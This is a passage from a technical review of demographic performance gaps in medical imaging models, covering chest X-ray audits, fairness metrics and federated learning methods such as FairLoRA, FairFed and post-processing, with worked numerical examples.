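| CheXpert only | 0 of 117 | 54 of 117 | 6 points |

Within each hospital, race groups differed in false alarm rates but not measurably in how well the models ranked their images. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the models typically raised false alarms on 13% of Hispanic patients' healthy images and 28% of white patients'. They detected 50% of disease in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients. A shared threshold produces this pattern when one group's scores are lower overall.

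Changing the pretraining made little difference. The median gap in false positive rates was about 10 points with race-balanced pretraining and about 9 with an untrained network with random parameters. A hospital that finds a race gap should therefore check its threshold before it pays for a new model. This advice is less useful for age, which had the largest gaps, because AUC also differed between age groups within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test whether new thresholds would remove any of the gaps.

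The table also shows the problem with merged test sets. All the Hispanic patients came from MIMIC-CXR and about three quarters of the Asian patients came from CheXpert, so comparing these groups largely meant comparing hospitals.

Other recent audits differ on how large demographic gaps are. Yang, Liu and colleagues found larger underdiagnosis gaps in CheXzero than among radiologists, and women, younger patients and Black patients fared worse in MIMIC-CXR. In PadChest, gaps between young and old patients exceeded 20 points for 45 of 48 findings. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports mostly small demographic gaps in AUC for a brain-scan model and attributes the main exceptions to scanner manufacturer. Some of the difference may come from the metric, since AUC doesn't show whether a decision threshold works poorly for one group.

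Some evidence also suggests that gaps at new hospitals can be narrowed. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), classifiers trained on MIMIC-CXR had underdiagnosis gaps between the best and worst groups of 35 points on NIH images and 60 on PadChest images. Pretraining on synthetic X-rays reduced these to 27 and 49. *On the Interplay of Human-AI Alignment, Fairness, and Performance Trade-offs in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that bringing models closer to human judgements narrowed age and sex gaps in 27 of 30 comparisons on outside data. Hospitals would still need to test models locally, and a gap of 49 points is still large.

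### Equal error rates against calibration

A smaller gap in error rates isn't always an improvement, because it can conflict with calibration. In this invented example, a high score means a 50% risk of disease in both groups and a low score a 5% risk:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients among those with a high score | 50 of 100 | 250 of 500 |
| Ill patients among those with a low score | 45 of 900 | 25 of 500 |
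| Ill patients missed | 45 of 95 (47%) | 25 of 275 (9%) |
| Healthy patients flagged | 50 of 905 (6%) | 250 of 725 (34%) |

A given score means the same risk in both groups, but the model misses five times the share of ill patients in group A as in group B because the disease is rarer in A. If training forces the scores of ill patients to have the same distribution in both groups, and does the same for healthy patients, a given score will mean a lower risk in A than in B.

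Parikh and colleagues measured this cost on CheXpert, in a test of recognising fluid in the lungs. They removed half the ill women from the data to make the disease rates more unequal:

| Training | Diagnostic AUC | Gap in error rates | Gap in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Group information removed across all patients | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Group information removed within each diagnosis | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

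Both methods narrowed one gap and opened the other. Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off among their "no finding" models, where those with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration. The correlation was −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race.

Separate thresholds for each group can avoid some of this, since the scores stay calibrated and only the decisions change. But two patients with the same risk may then get different decisions, and the hospital has to record each patient's group and be willing to use it.

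A gap can also close because a model gets worse for the group it served best, which researchers call levelling down. If a model misses 10% of ill men and 20% of ill women, a new version that misses 20% of both has no gap, but men are worse off and women are no better off. *FairLLaVA* (2026) points out that several general and medical AI models that write X-ray reports look fair because they are similarly weak for every group. Audits should give each group's error rate as well as the gap.

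### Unreliable labels and small groups

Labeling errors can create or hide a gap in measured miss rates between groups. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men are ill, and that 70 of each have obvious disease and 30 have subtle disease. A model finds 90% of the obvious cases and 40% of the subtle ones, so it misses 25% of both groups. If the labels come from radiologists' reports that omit the subtle cases in women only, the women's measured miss rate falls to 10% while the men's stays at 25%. An auditor would conclude that the model underdiagnoses men. Moving to a hospital with better labels for women would change the measured gap even if the model made the same predictions.

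Differences in disease prevalence also complicate the comparison, so some researchers resample the test set so that every group has the same size and disease rate. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) does this. When Yang and colleagues tried it, some gaps shrank but large ones remained, so differences in prevalence weren't the only cause.

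A more basic problem is that some groups are too small for a reliable comparison. Yang, Liu and colleagues report a 100-point gap between young and old patients in PadChest for recognising a breathing tube in the neck. Only 163 X-rays in total were labelled with that tube. If the patients' ages were typical of PadChest, about 14 of those X-rays were of patients aged 18 to 40.

Even when a model performs equally well for all groups, the measured gap between the best and worst group will be above zero by chance. Lotfinia and colleagues estimated that chance alone would produce a race gap in AUC of about 0.046 in MIMIC-CXR, where the observed median gap was 0.060. The analysis could also have missed a real difference of several hundredths, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the groups are equal. Treating several X-rays of one patient as independent makes chance differences look significant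 too often. When the team shuffled race labels among patients, so that any gap was due to chance, tests that treated images as independent still found a significant gap in false positive rates 52% of the time, compared with 5% for tests that used patients as the unit of analysis.

### What a federation can use

None of these audits trained a federated model, so they can't show whether averaging hospitals' models widens or narrows gaps between patient groups. A shortcut that works at only one hospital might fade in the average, or it might spread to the others if that hospital holds most of the images.

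In a federation, a fairness test at one hospital doesn't show that the model is fair at the others, and correcting the model at one site can harm patients at another. Each hospital needs to count missed cases and false alarms by demographic group among its own patients, at the threshold it uses. It can then adjust that threshold without changing the shared parameters.

Small hospitals will struggle to do this alone. A hospital needs about 290 ill patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a model misses 30% of them in one group and 20% in the other. Adding up all the hospitals' counts would mix differences between hospitals with differences between groups, as happened in the merged X-ray collections. A federation can instead calculate the gap within each hospital and average those gaps. But the average could be zero if a model misses more women at one hospital and more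 men at another. The federation therefore also has to report each hospital's gap with its uncertainty, even when the gap is too imprecise to be conclusive for any one hospital.

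## Does federated training narrow or widen gaps between patient groups?

A hospital that treats few patients from a particular group has little data for training a model on them, but its partners may have more. Alam, Littlefield and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing segmentation fairness through curriculum learning and progressive loss*, used hip X-rays from five collection sites. One site had 5 Black patients out of 129, and another had 157 out of 213. A network trained only at the first site would have data from just those 5 Black patients, while a shared network could learn from all 318 across the five sites.

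Averaging can also pass one hospital's bias on to the others. Suppose five hospitals of equal size train a model that adds a number $b$ to the log-odds of illness for women. The best $b$ is 0 at four hospitals. At the fifth, the labels come from reports that often miss the disease in women, so local training moves $b$ to −2. The server's average is −0.4. For a woman whose true risk is 50%, the shared model would predict 40%, compared with 12% from the fifth hospital's own model and 50% from the other hospitals' own models. Joining therefore makes predictions for women more accurate at the fifth hospital and less accurate at the other four.

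Pooling the images would spread the faulty labels too. To isolate the effect of averaging, researchers have to compare models trained at a single hospital, on pooled data and by federation. The change from single-hospital training to pooling shows the effect of the partners' data, and the change from pooling to federation shows the effect of exchanging parameters instead of images. A model can perform poorly for a small group spread over every hospital under both pooled training and FedAvg, since they minimise the same average loss.

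### Bias propagation in census records and face photographs

Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, made this three-way comparison, but not with medical images. They split US census records by place into 51 parties, each with 1,000 people for training and 2,000 for testing. They trained small networks to predict income, health coverage or employment from data that included sex and race. In a separate experiment, they trained networks to predict age from photographs of celebrities' faces.

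The table gives the equalised-odds gap, which is the largest difference between any two groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. The figures are averages over the parties and five runs.

| Task and groups | Alone | Pooled | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Health coverage, by sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
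| Health coverage, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, by sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Age from faces, by sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

Federated training raised accuracy on every task compared with training alone. It widened the gap between patient groups in three rows and narrowed it in four. These results support the paper's warning that federated learning can harm group fairness, but they don't show that it generally does.

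Chang and Shokri also conclude that the averaging algorithm itself adds bias. The income and face results provide some support for this. For income by sex, however, 0.031 of the 0.052 increase also appeared with pooling, and the remaining 0.021 is smaller than the pooled model's variation between runs. For health coverage and employment, the gaps were nearly equal under pooled and federated training.

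They traced how bias spreads by recomputing each round's average without one party's update and measuring how every party's gaps changed. On the income task, the parties whose own models were most biased tended to widen the gaps of others. This is better evidence that bias spreads than the correlation they also report, in which the most biased parties gained the most fairness from joining. Every party receives the same model, so those that started with the widest gaps would tend to gain most even if no bias spread.

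Much of the bias by sex passed through 104 of the network's 1,792 parameters, the ones attached directly to the input for sex. Multiplying them by 0.1 after training cut the gap from 0.198 to 0.05, and accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 77.9%. An X-ray network has no separate input for sex but can infer it from many features of the image, so hospitals would struggle to find a similarly small set of parameters to shrink.

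In the main face experiment, the photographs were split randomly among the parties, so no party should have been much more biased than another. The gap was still wider with FedAvg than with pooling, which a few biased parties can't explain.

### FairFedMed: eye scans and chest X-rays

*FairFedMed* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for group fairness in federated medical imaging. Its eye dataset contains one fundus image (a flat picture of the back of the eye) and one 3D OCT scan for each of 16,681 patients at Massachusetts Eye and Ear. The task is to recognise glaucoma, which 49.0% of the patients have. Li and colleagues divided the patients into three simulated sites of similar size, with slightly different mixes of sex, race, language and ethnicity. All the images come from one manufacturer's devices, so the sites differ mainly in their patients.

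The chest dataset has two clients, with 10,000 X-rays from CheXpert and 10,000 from MIMIC-CXR. Li and colleagues sampled both so that 40.5% of the images in each show disease. This removes label shift between the hospitals, although disease rates within an age or race group can still differ. Group comparisons are less confounded as a result, but they can't show how well the methods would work with the different disease rates of real hospitals.

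The benchmark compares five existing methods, including FedAvg, with a new one called FairLoRA. FairLoRA starts from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. It keeps each of the network's original weight matrices $W_0$ fixed and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + U S_g V.$$

All patients share $U$ and $V$, which define a set of possible adjustments. $S_g$ sets how strongly each adjustment applies to patients in group $g$. With 12 adjustments to a 768-by-768 matrix, $U$ and $V$ together have 18,432 numbers and each $S_g$ has only 12. The model therefore has to learn only $S_g$ from a small group's own images, and it learns $U$ and $V$ from all patients' images. An image of a Black patient updates $U$, $V$ and the $S_g$ for Black patients, and the server averages each part across hospitals.

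FairLoRA needs the patient's group as an input, even after training. If the group is unknown, it mixes the $S_g$ matrices according to each group's share of the population. In a test by race on OCT scans, this lowered the AUC only from 83.3% to 82.8%. FairLoRA also handles only one attribute at a time, so a hospital can adapt it to race or language but not both.

### Equity-scaled AUC and two other measures

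Li and colleagues prefer a score called equity-scaled AUC, which lowers the overall AUC when groups differ from it:

$$\text{equity-scaled AUC} = \frac{\text{AUC}}{1+\sum_g |\text{AUC}-\text{AUC}_g|}.$$

At one simulated eye site, FedAvg had an overall AUC of 74.6% on fundus images, with 81.5% for Asian patients, 78.6% for Black patients and 71.9% for white patients. These differ from the overall AUC by 6.9, 4.0 and 2.7 points, which add up to 13.6 points, or 0.136. Dividing the overall AUC by one plus this sum gives a score of $74.6/1.136 = 65.7$.

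They also report two measures that depend on a threshold. The equal opportunity difference is the gap between groups in the share of ill patients the model flags. The statistical parity difference is the same gap measured over all patients.

The table compares FairLoRA with PromptFL, in which hospitals keep CLIP fixed and train only the text prompt that goes with the images. Each cell gives PromptFL's result first, and patients are grouped by race.

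| PromptFL / FairLoRA | AUC (%) | Equity-scaled AUC | Equal opportunity difference (points) | Statistical parity difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundus, site 2 | 72.6 / 80.2 | 68.0 / 73.0 | 15.0 / 19.8 | 4.2 / 18.0 |
| Fundus, site 3 | 74.7 / 78.7 | 71.3 / 70.9 | 9.7 / 28.0 | 16.4 / 27.4 |
| OCT, site 2 | 78.3 / 82.8 | 68.9 / 72.9 | 15.1 / 17.2 | 13.1 / 16.0 |
| OCT, site 3 | 78.1 / 83.4 | 70.4 / 76.1 | 15.9 / 16.2 | 6.9 / 11.9 |
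| Chest, MIMIC-CXR | 78.7 / 84.2 | 70.8 / 81.2 | 21.1 / 6.4 | 8.4 / 3.6 |

FairLoRA had a higher AUC than PromptFL in every row and a higher equity-scaled AUC in four of the five. But on the eye images, both of its threshold-based gaps were wider than PromptFL's at both sites. The equal opportunity differences on OCT scans are too similar to separate the two methods, but at fundus site 3 FairLoRA's was nearly three times PromptFL's. On the MIMIC-CXR images, FairLoRA did better on all four measures. The chest comparison doesn't include FedAvg, the standard method, so we can't tell whether FairLoRA would beat it on those images.

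Compared with FedAvg on the fundus images, FairLoRA raised the AUC for white patients at the site in the worked example from 71.9% to 81.2% but lowered it for Black patients from 78.6% to 72.7%. The equity-scaled score still rose from 65.7 to 73.0. FedAvg's threshold-based gaps are harder to use because the same two equal opportunity differences by race, 23.5 and 19.4 points, appear for both fundus images and OCT scans, which looks like a copying error.

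### Which measure should decide?

A uniformly weak model can't score well on equity-scaled AUC, which is why *FairLLaVA* uses a similar score for written X-ray reports. But equity-scaled AUC penalises a group for being above the average as much as for being below it. In the worked example, if the AUC for Asian patients fell from 81.5% to 74.6% and the other figures stayed the same, the score would rise from 65.7 to 69.9, even though no patient would be better off.

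It also leaves out the threshold, although the chest X-ray audit by Lotfinia and colleagues showed that groups with similar AUCs can have very different error rates. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) addresses this problem with a training method that penalises the groups with the most extreme scores at each update, across age, sex and race together. The method, which isn't specific to federated training, narrowed gaps in error rates on two imaging datasets with little effect on AUC.

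Statistical parity is a poor target for diagnosis because flagging equal shares of two groups forces errors when their disease rates differ, as Parikh and colleagues showed with their bound. The equal opportunity difference is more relevant because it compares how often disease is missed in each group, but it ignores false alarms, so a model that flags everyone has a difference of zero.

A hospital deciding whether to use a model should therefore first check each group's missed cases and false alarms at the hospital's own threshold. Each group's AUC then helps show whether a new threshold might be enough to fix any gaps. FairLoRA's wide gaps on the eye images may come partly from the choice of threshold. The model already requires the patient's group, so setting a separate threshold for each group would need no extra information.

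### Hip and knee X-rays from five sites

Alam and colleagues studied models that draw outlines on images rather than make diagnoses. They used one image from each of 761 hip patients and 707 knee patients in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, and treated each of the five collection sites as a client. They scored outlines by intersection over union (IoU), the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. The gap in the table is the difference in mean IoU between the best and worst demographic groups.

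| Training | Hip IoU | Hip gap | Knee IoU | Knee gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, ordinary | 0.920 | 0.0067 | 0.924 | 0.0093 |
| FedAvg, ordinary | 0.898 | 0.0093 | 0.912 | 0.0086 |
| Pooled, balanced curriculum | 0.966 | 0.0004 | 0.966 | 0.0005 |
| FedAvg, curriculum and tiered loss | 0.974 | 0.0004 | 0.948 | 0.0011 |
| FedIoUoutlier, curriculum and tiered loss | 0.976 | 0.0005 | 0.973 | 0.0003 |

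With ordinary training, federation slightly widened the gap for hips and slightly narrowed it for knees. The local training method affected the gap much more. The balanced curriculum starts with a fifth of the images, drawn evenly from the groups, then adds the rest in order from easy to hard. The tiered loss gives more weight to badly outlined images late in training.

FedIoUoutlier weights each site by its IoU and leaves out sites with unusually low scores. The weighting changes little, since sites scoring 0.90 and 0.97 get nearly equal weights. Leaving sites out is riskier, because a hospital's score may be low due to its patients differing from the rest. Alam and colleagues point out that an excluded site still receives the improved model in the next round, but they acknowledge that weighting by IoU could favour sites that already do well.

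The smallest differences in the table mean little. The hip data include only 94 Black men, about 19 of them in the test set, and the tables do not include the spread over repeated runs. In the full results, some rows for different methods are identical to the last digit. The significance tests compare overall IoU, so they provide no evidence about the gaps between groups.

### Correcting a gap during or after training

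*Local reweighting* changes how much each patient counts within a hospital. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a version, FedIDA, in *Toward Fair Federated Learning under Demographic Disparities and Data Imbalance*. FedIDA uses no images. It balances the number of cases in each combination of group and outcome, such as women who recovered, by adding slightly altered copies of the rare cases. It also penalizes different scores for people who have the same outcome but belong to different groups.

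The FedIDA experiments used a census dataset and 7,425 records of cardiac arrests outside hospital, which were divided among four simulated clients by age and race. On the cardiac-arrest records, with a simple logistic model, FedIDA reduced the gap in false positive rates from 0.180 with FedAvg to 0.136, but the AUC also fell from 0.885 to 0.856. The extra copies alone reduced the gap to 0.148 and the AUC to 0.874, so most of the reduction in the gap didn't need the penalty. With images, the extra copies would carry the same risk of memorisation as class balancing.

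*Fairness-aware aggregation* changes how much weight the server gives each hospital's update. In FairFed, each hospital reports the gap between groups among its own patients, and the server gives more weight to hospitals whose gap is close to that of the whole federation. q-FedAvg instead responds to each hospital's overall loss, so it misses a gap between groups that exists inside every hospital.

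In *post-processing*, federated training stays the same, and each hospital corrects the finished model with its own data. Zhou and Goel (2025) tested two ways of doing this in *A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework*. A hospital can retrain the last layer with a fairness penalty, or it can randomly change some of the model's predictions, with probabilities that depend on the patient's group.

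Random changes can equalise error rates by making the model worse for one group. Suppose it finds 90% of ill men and 70% of ill women, with false alarms for 10% of healthy patients of either sex. The hospital could keep a man's positive result with a probability of 77.5% and turn a negative one into a positive with a probability of 2.5%. The model would then find

$$0.9 \times 77.5\% + 0.1 \times 2.5\% = 70\%$$

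of ill men, still with 10% false alarms. This is levelling down: the gap is gone, but three times as many ill men go undiagnosed. On heart traces, Zhou and Goel's version cut the average gap between age groups from 34 to 4 points, while balanced accuracy fell from 79% to 68%.

The loss of accuracy was much smaller on chest X-rays. Zhou and Goel used 73,669 images from the NIH collection, split across four simulated hospitals, to detect fluid around the lungs. In their most uneven division, the average equalised-odds gap between men and women was 6.1 points with FedAvg, 3.1 with FairFed, 3.9 with random changes and 3.7 with a retrained last layer. Balanced accuracy stayed between 84% and 85%.

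These averages again hide differences between hospitals. In a more even split, FairFed widened the gap at one hospital from 3.5 to 6.1 points, and random changes widened it at another from 5.6 to 8.0. In the uneven split, the hospital with the smallest gap under FedAvg, 1.3 points, had a balanced accuracy of 58%, not far above guessing.

### Small groups, missing records and privacy

Each site in the eye dataset has about 1,100 test patients, and 1.6% of patients in the dataset prefer Spanish, which makes about 18 per site. On OCT scans, PromptFL, FairLoRA and a third method all had an AUC of 87.5% for Spanish speakers at site 3 in every run. This can easily happen when a score depends on so few people. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their patients come mainly from an affluent urban area and include too few Asian, Hispanic and non-English-speaking people.

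Combining attributes makes the groups even smaller. If race, sex and age were independent, a site's test set would include about 21 Asian women under 60, roughly ten of them with glaucoma. That is far fewer than the 290 or so ill patients per group needed to compare miss rates in the earlier example. Mir, Abbas and Lee (2026), in *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, reviewed 38 studies and found that only four considered intersecting attributes.

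Hospitals that haven't recorded patients' demographic groups can't use most of these methods. In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) suggest sorting images by appearance and reducing the performance gaps between the resulting clusters. On their benchmark, this also narrowed gaps between demographic groups, although training used no demographic labels. They didn't test it in a federation, where the clusters might reflect differences between scanners rather than between patients.

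Privacy limits what hospitals can share about small groups. FairFed needs each hospital's gap in every round. In FairLoRA, only a group's own patients shape its $S_g$, so a hospital with one Spanish-speaking patient would send the server values that depend closely on that patient's data. Encryption can give the server a sum without revealing each hospital's contribution, but then the federation can't check each hospital's gap.

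Noise added to the shared figures can make them useless for a small group. If a model misses 3 of 10 ill patients in a group, adding noise with a standard deviation of 3 to that count could easily put the reported miss rate anywhere from 0 to 60%. Noise in the model's parameters can also reduce accuracy and widen the gap between groups. In Alam and colleagues' hip experiment with the curriculum and tiered loss, parameter noise lowered the mean IoU from 0.974 to 0.896 and widened the group gap from 0.0004 to 0.0041. Post-processing avoids the problem of noisy group figures because the group records never leave the hospital.

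### Training alone, federated or pooled

None of these studies compares group gaps under all three kinds of training on medical images from separate hospitals.

| Study | Data | Alone | Pooled | Federated | Clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and Shokri | Census records, face photographs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Places; random split for faces |
| Wu and colleagues | Census and cardiac-arrest records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Simulated |
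| Li and colleagues, eyes | Fundus images, OCT scans | Yes, for FairLoRA | No | Yes | Simulated, from one hospital |
| Li and colleagues, chest | X-rays | No | No | Yes | Two real hospitals' data |
| Alam and colleagues | Hip and knee X-rays | No | Yes | Yes | Five sites of one study |
| Zhou and Goel | Chest X-rays and other data | No | No | Yes | Simulated |

The partial comparisons give mixed results. In the eye data, federated FairLoRA had overall, group and equity-scaled AUCs 1 to 3 points higher on average than FairLoRA trained at each site alone. This suggests that sharing helped the groups, but AUC doesn't show what happened to missed cases. On the cardiac-arrest records, the logistic model's gap in false positive rates was 0.187 alone, 0.184 pooled and 0.180 with FedAvg. A small neural network's gap rose instead, from 0.099 alone to 0.112 pooled and 0.118 with FedAvg. All these differences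 are small compared with the variation between clients.

Researchers could make the missing comparison with the chest part of FairFedMed. Its images come from two hospitals and are labelled with each patient's race, age and sex. Researchers would need to train a model at each hospital alone and another on the pooled images, then count missed cases and false alarms by group at each hospital. Keeping each collection's natural disease rate would also restore the label shift that the 40.5% sampling removed.
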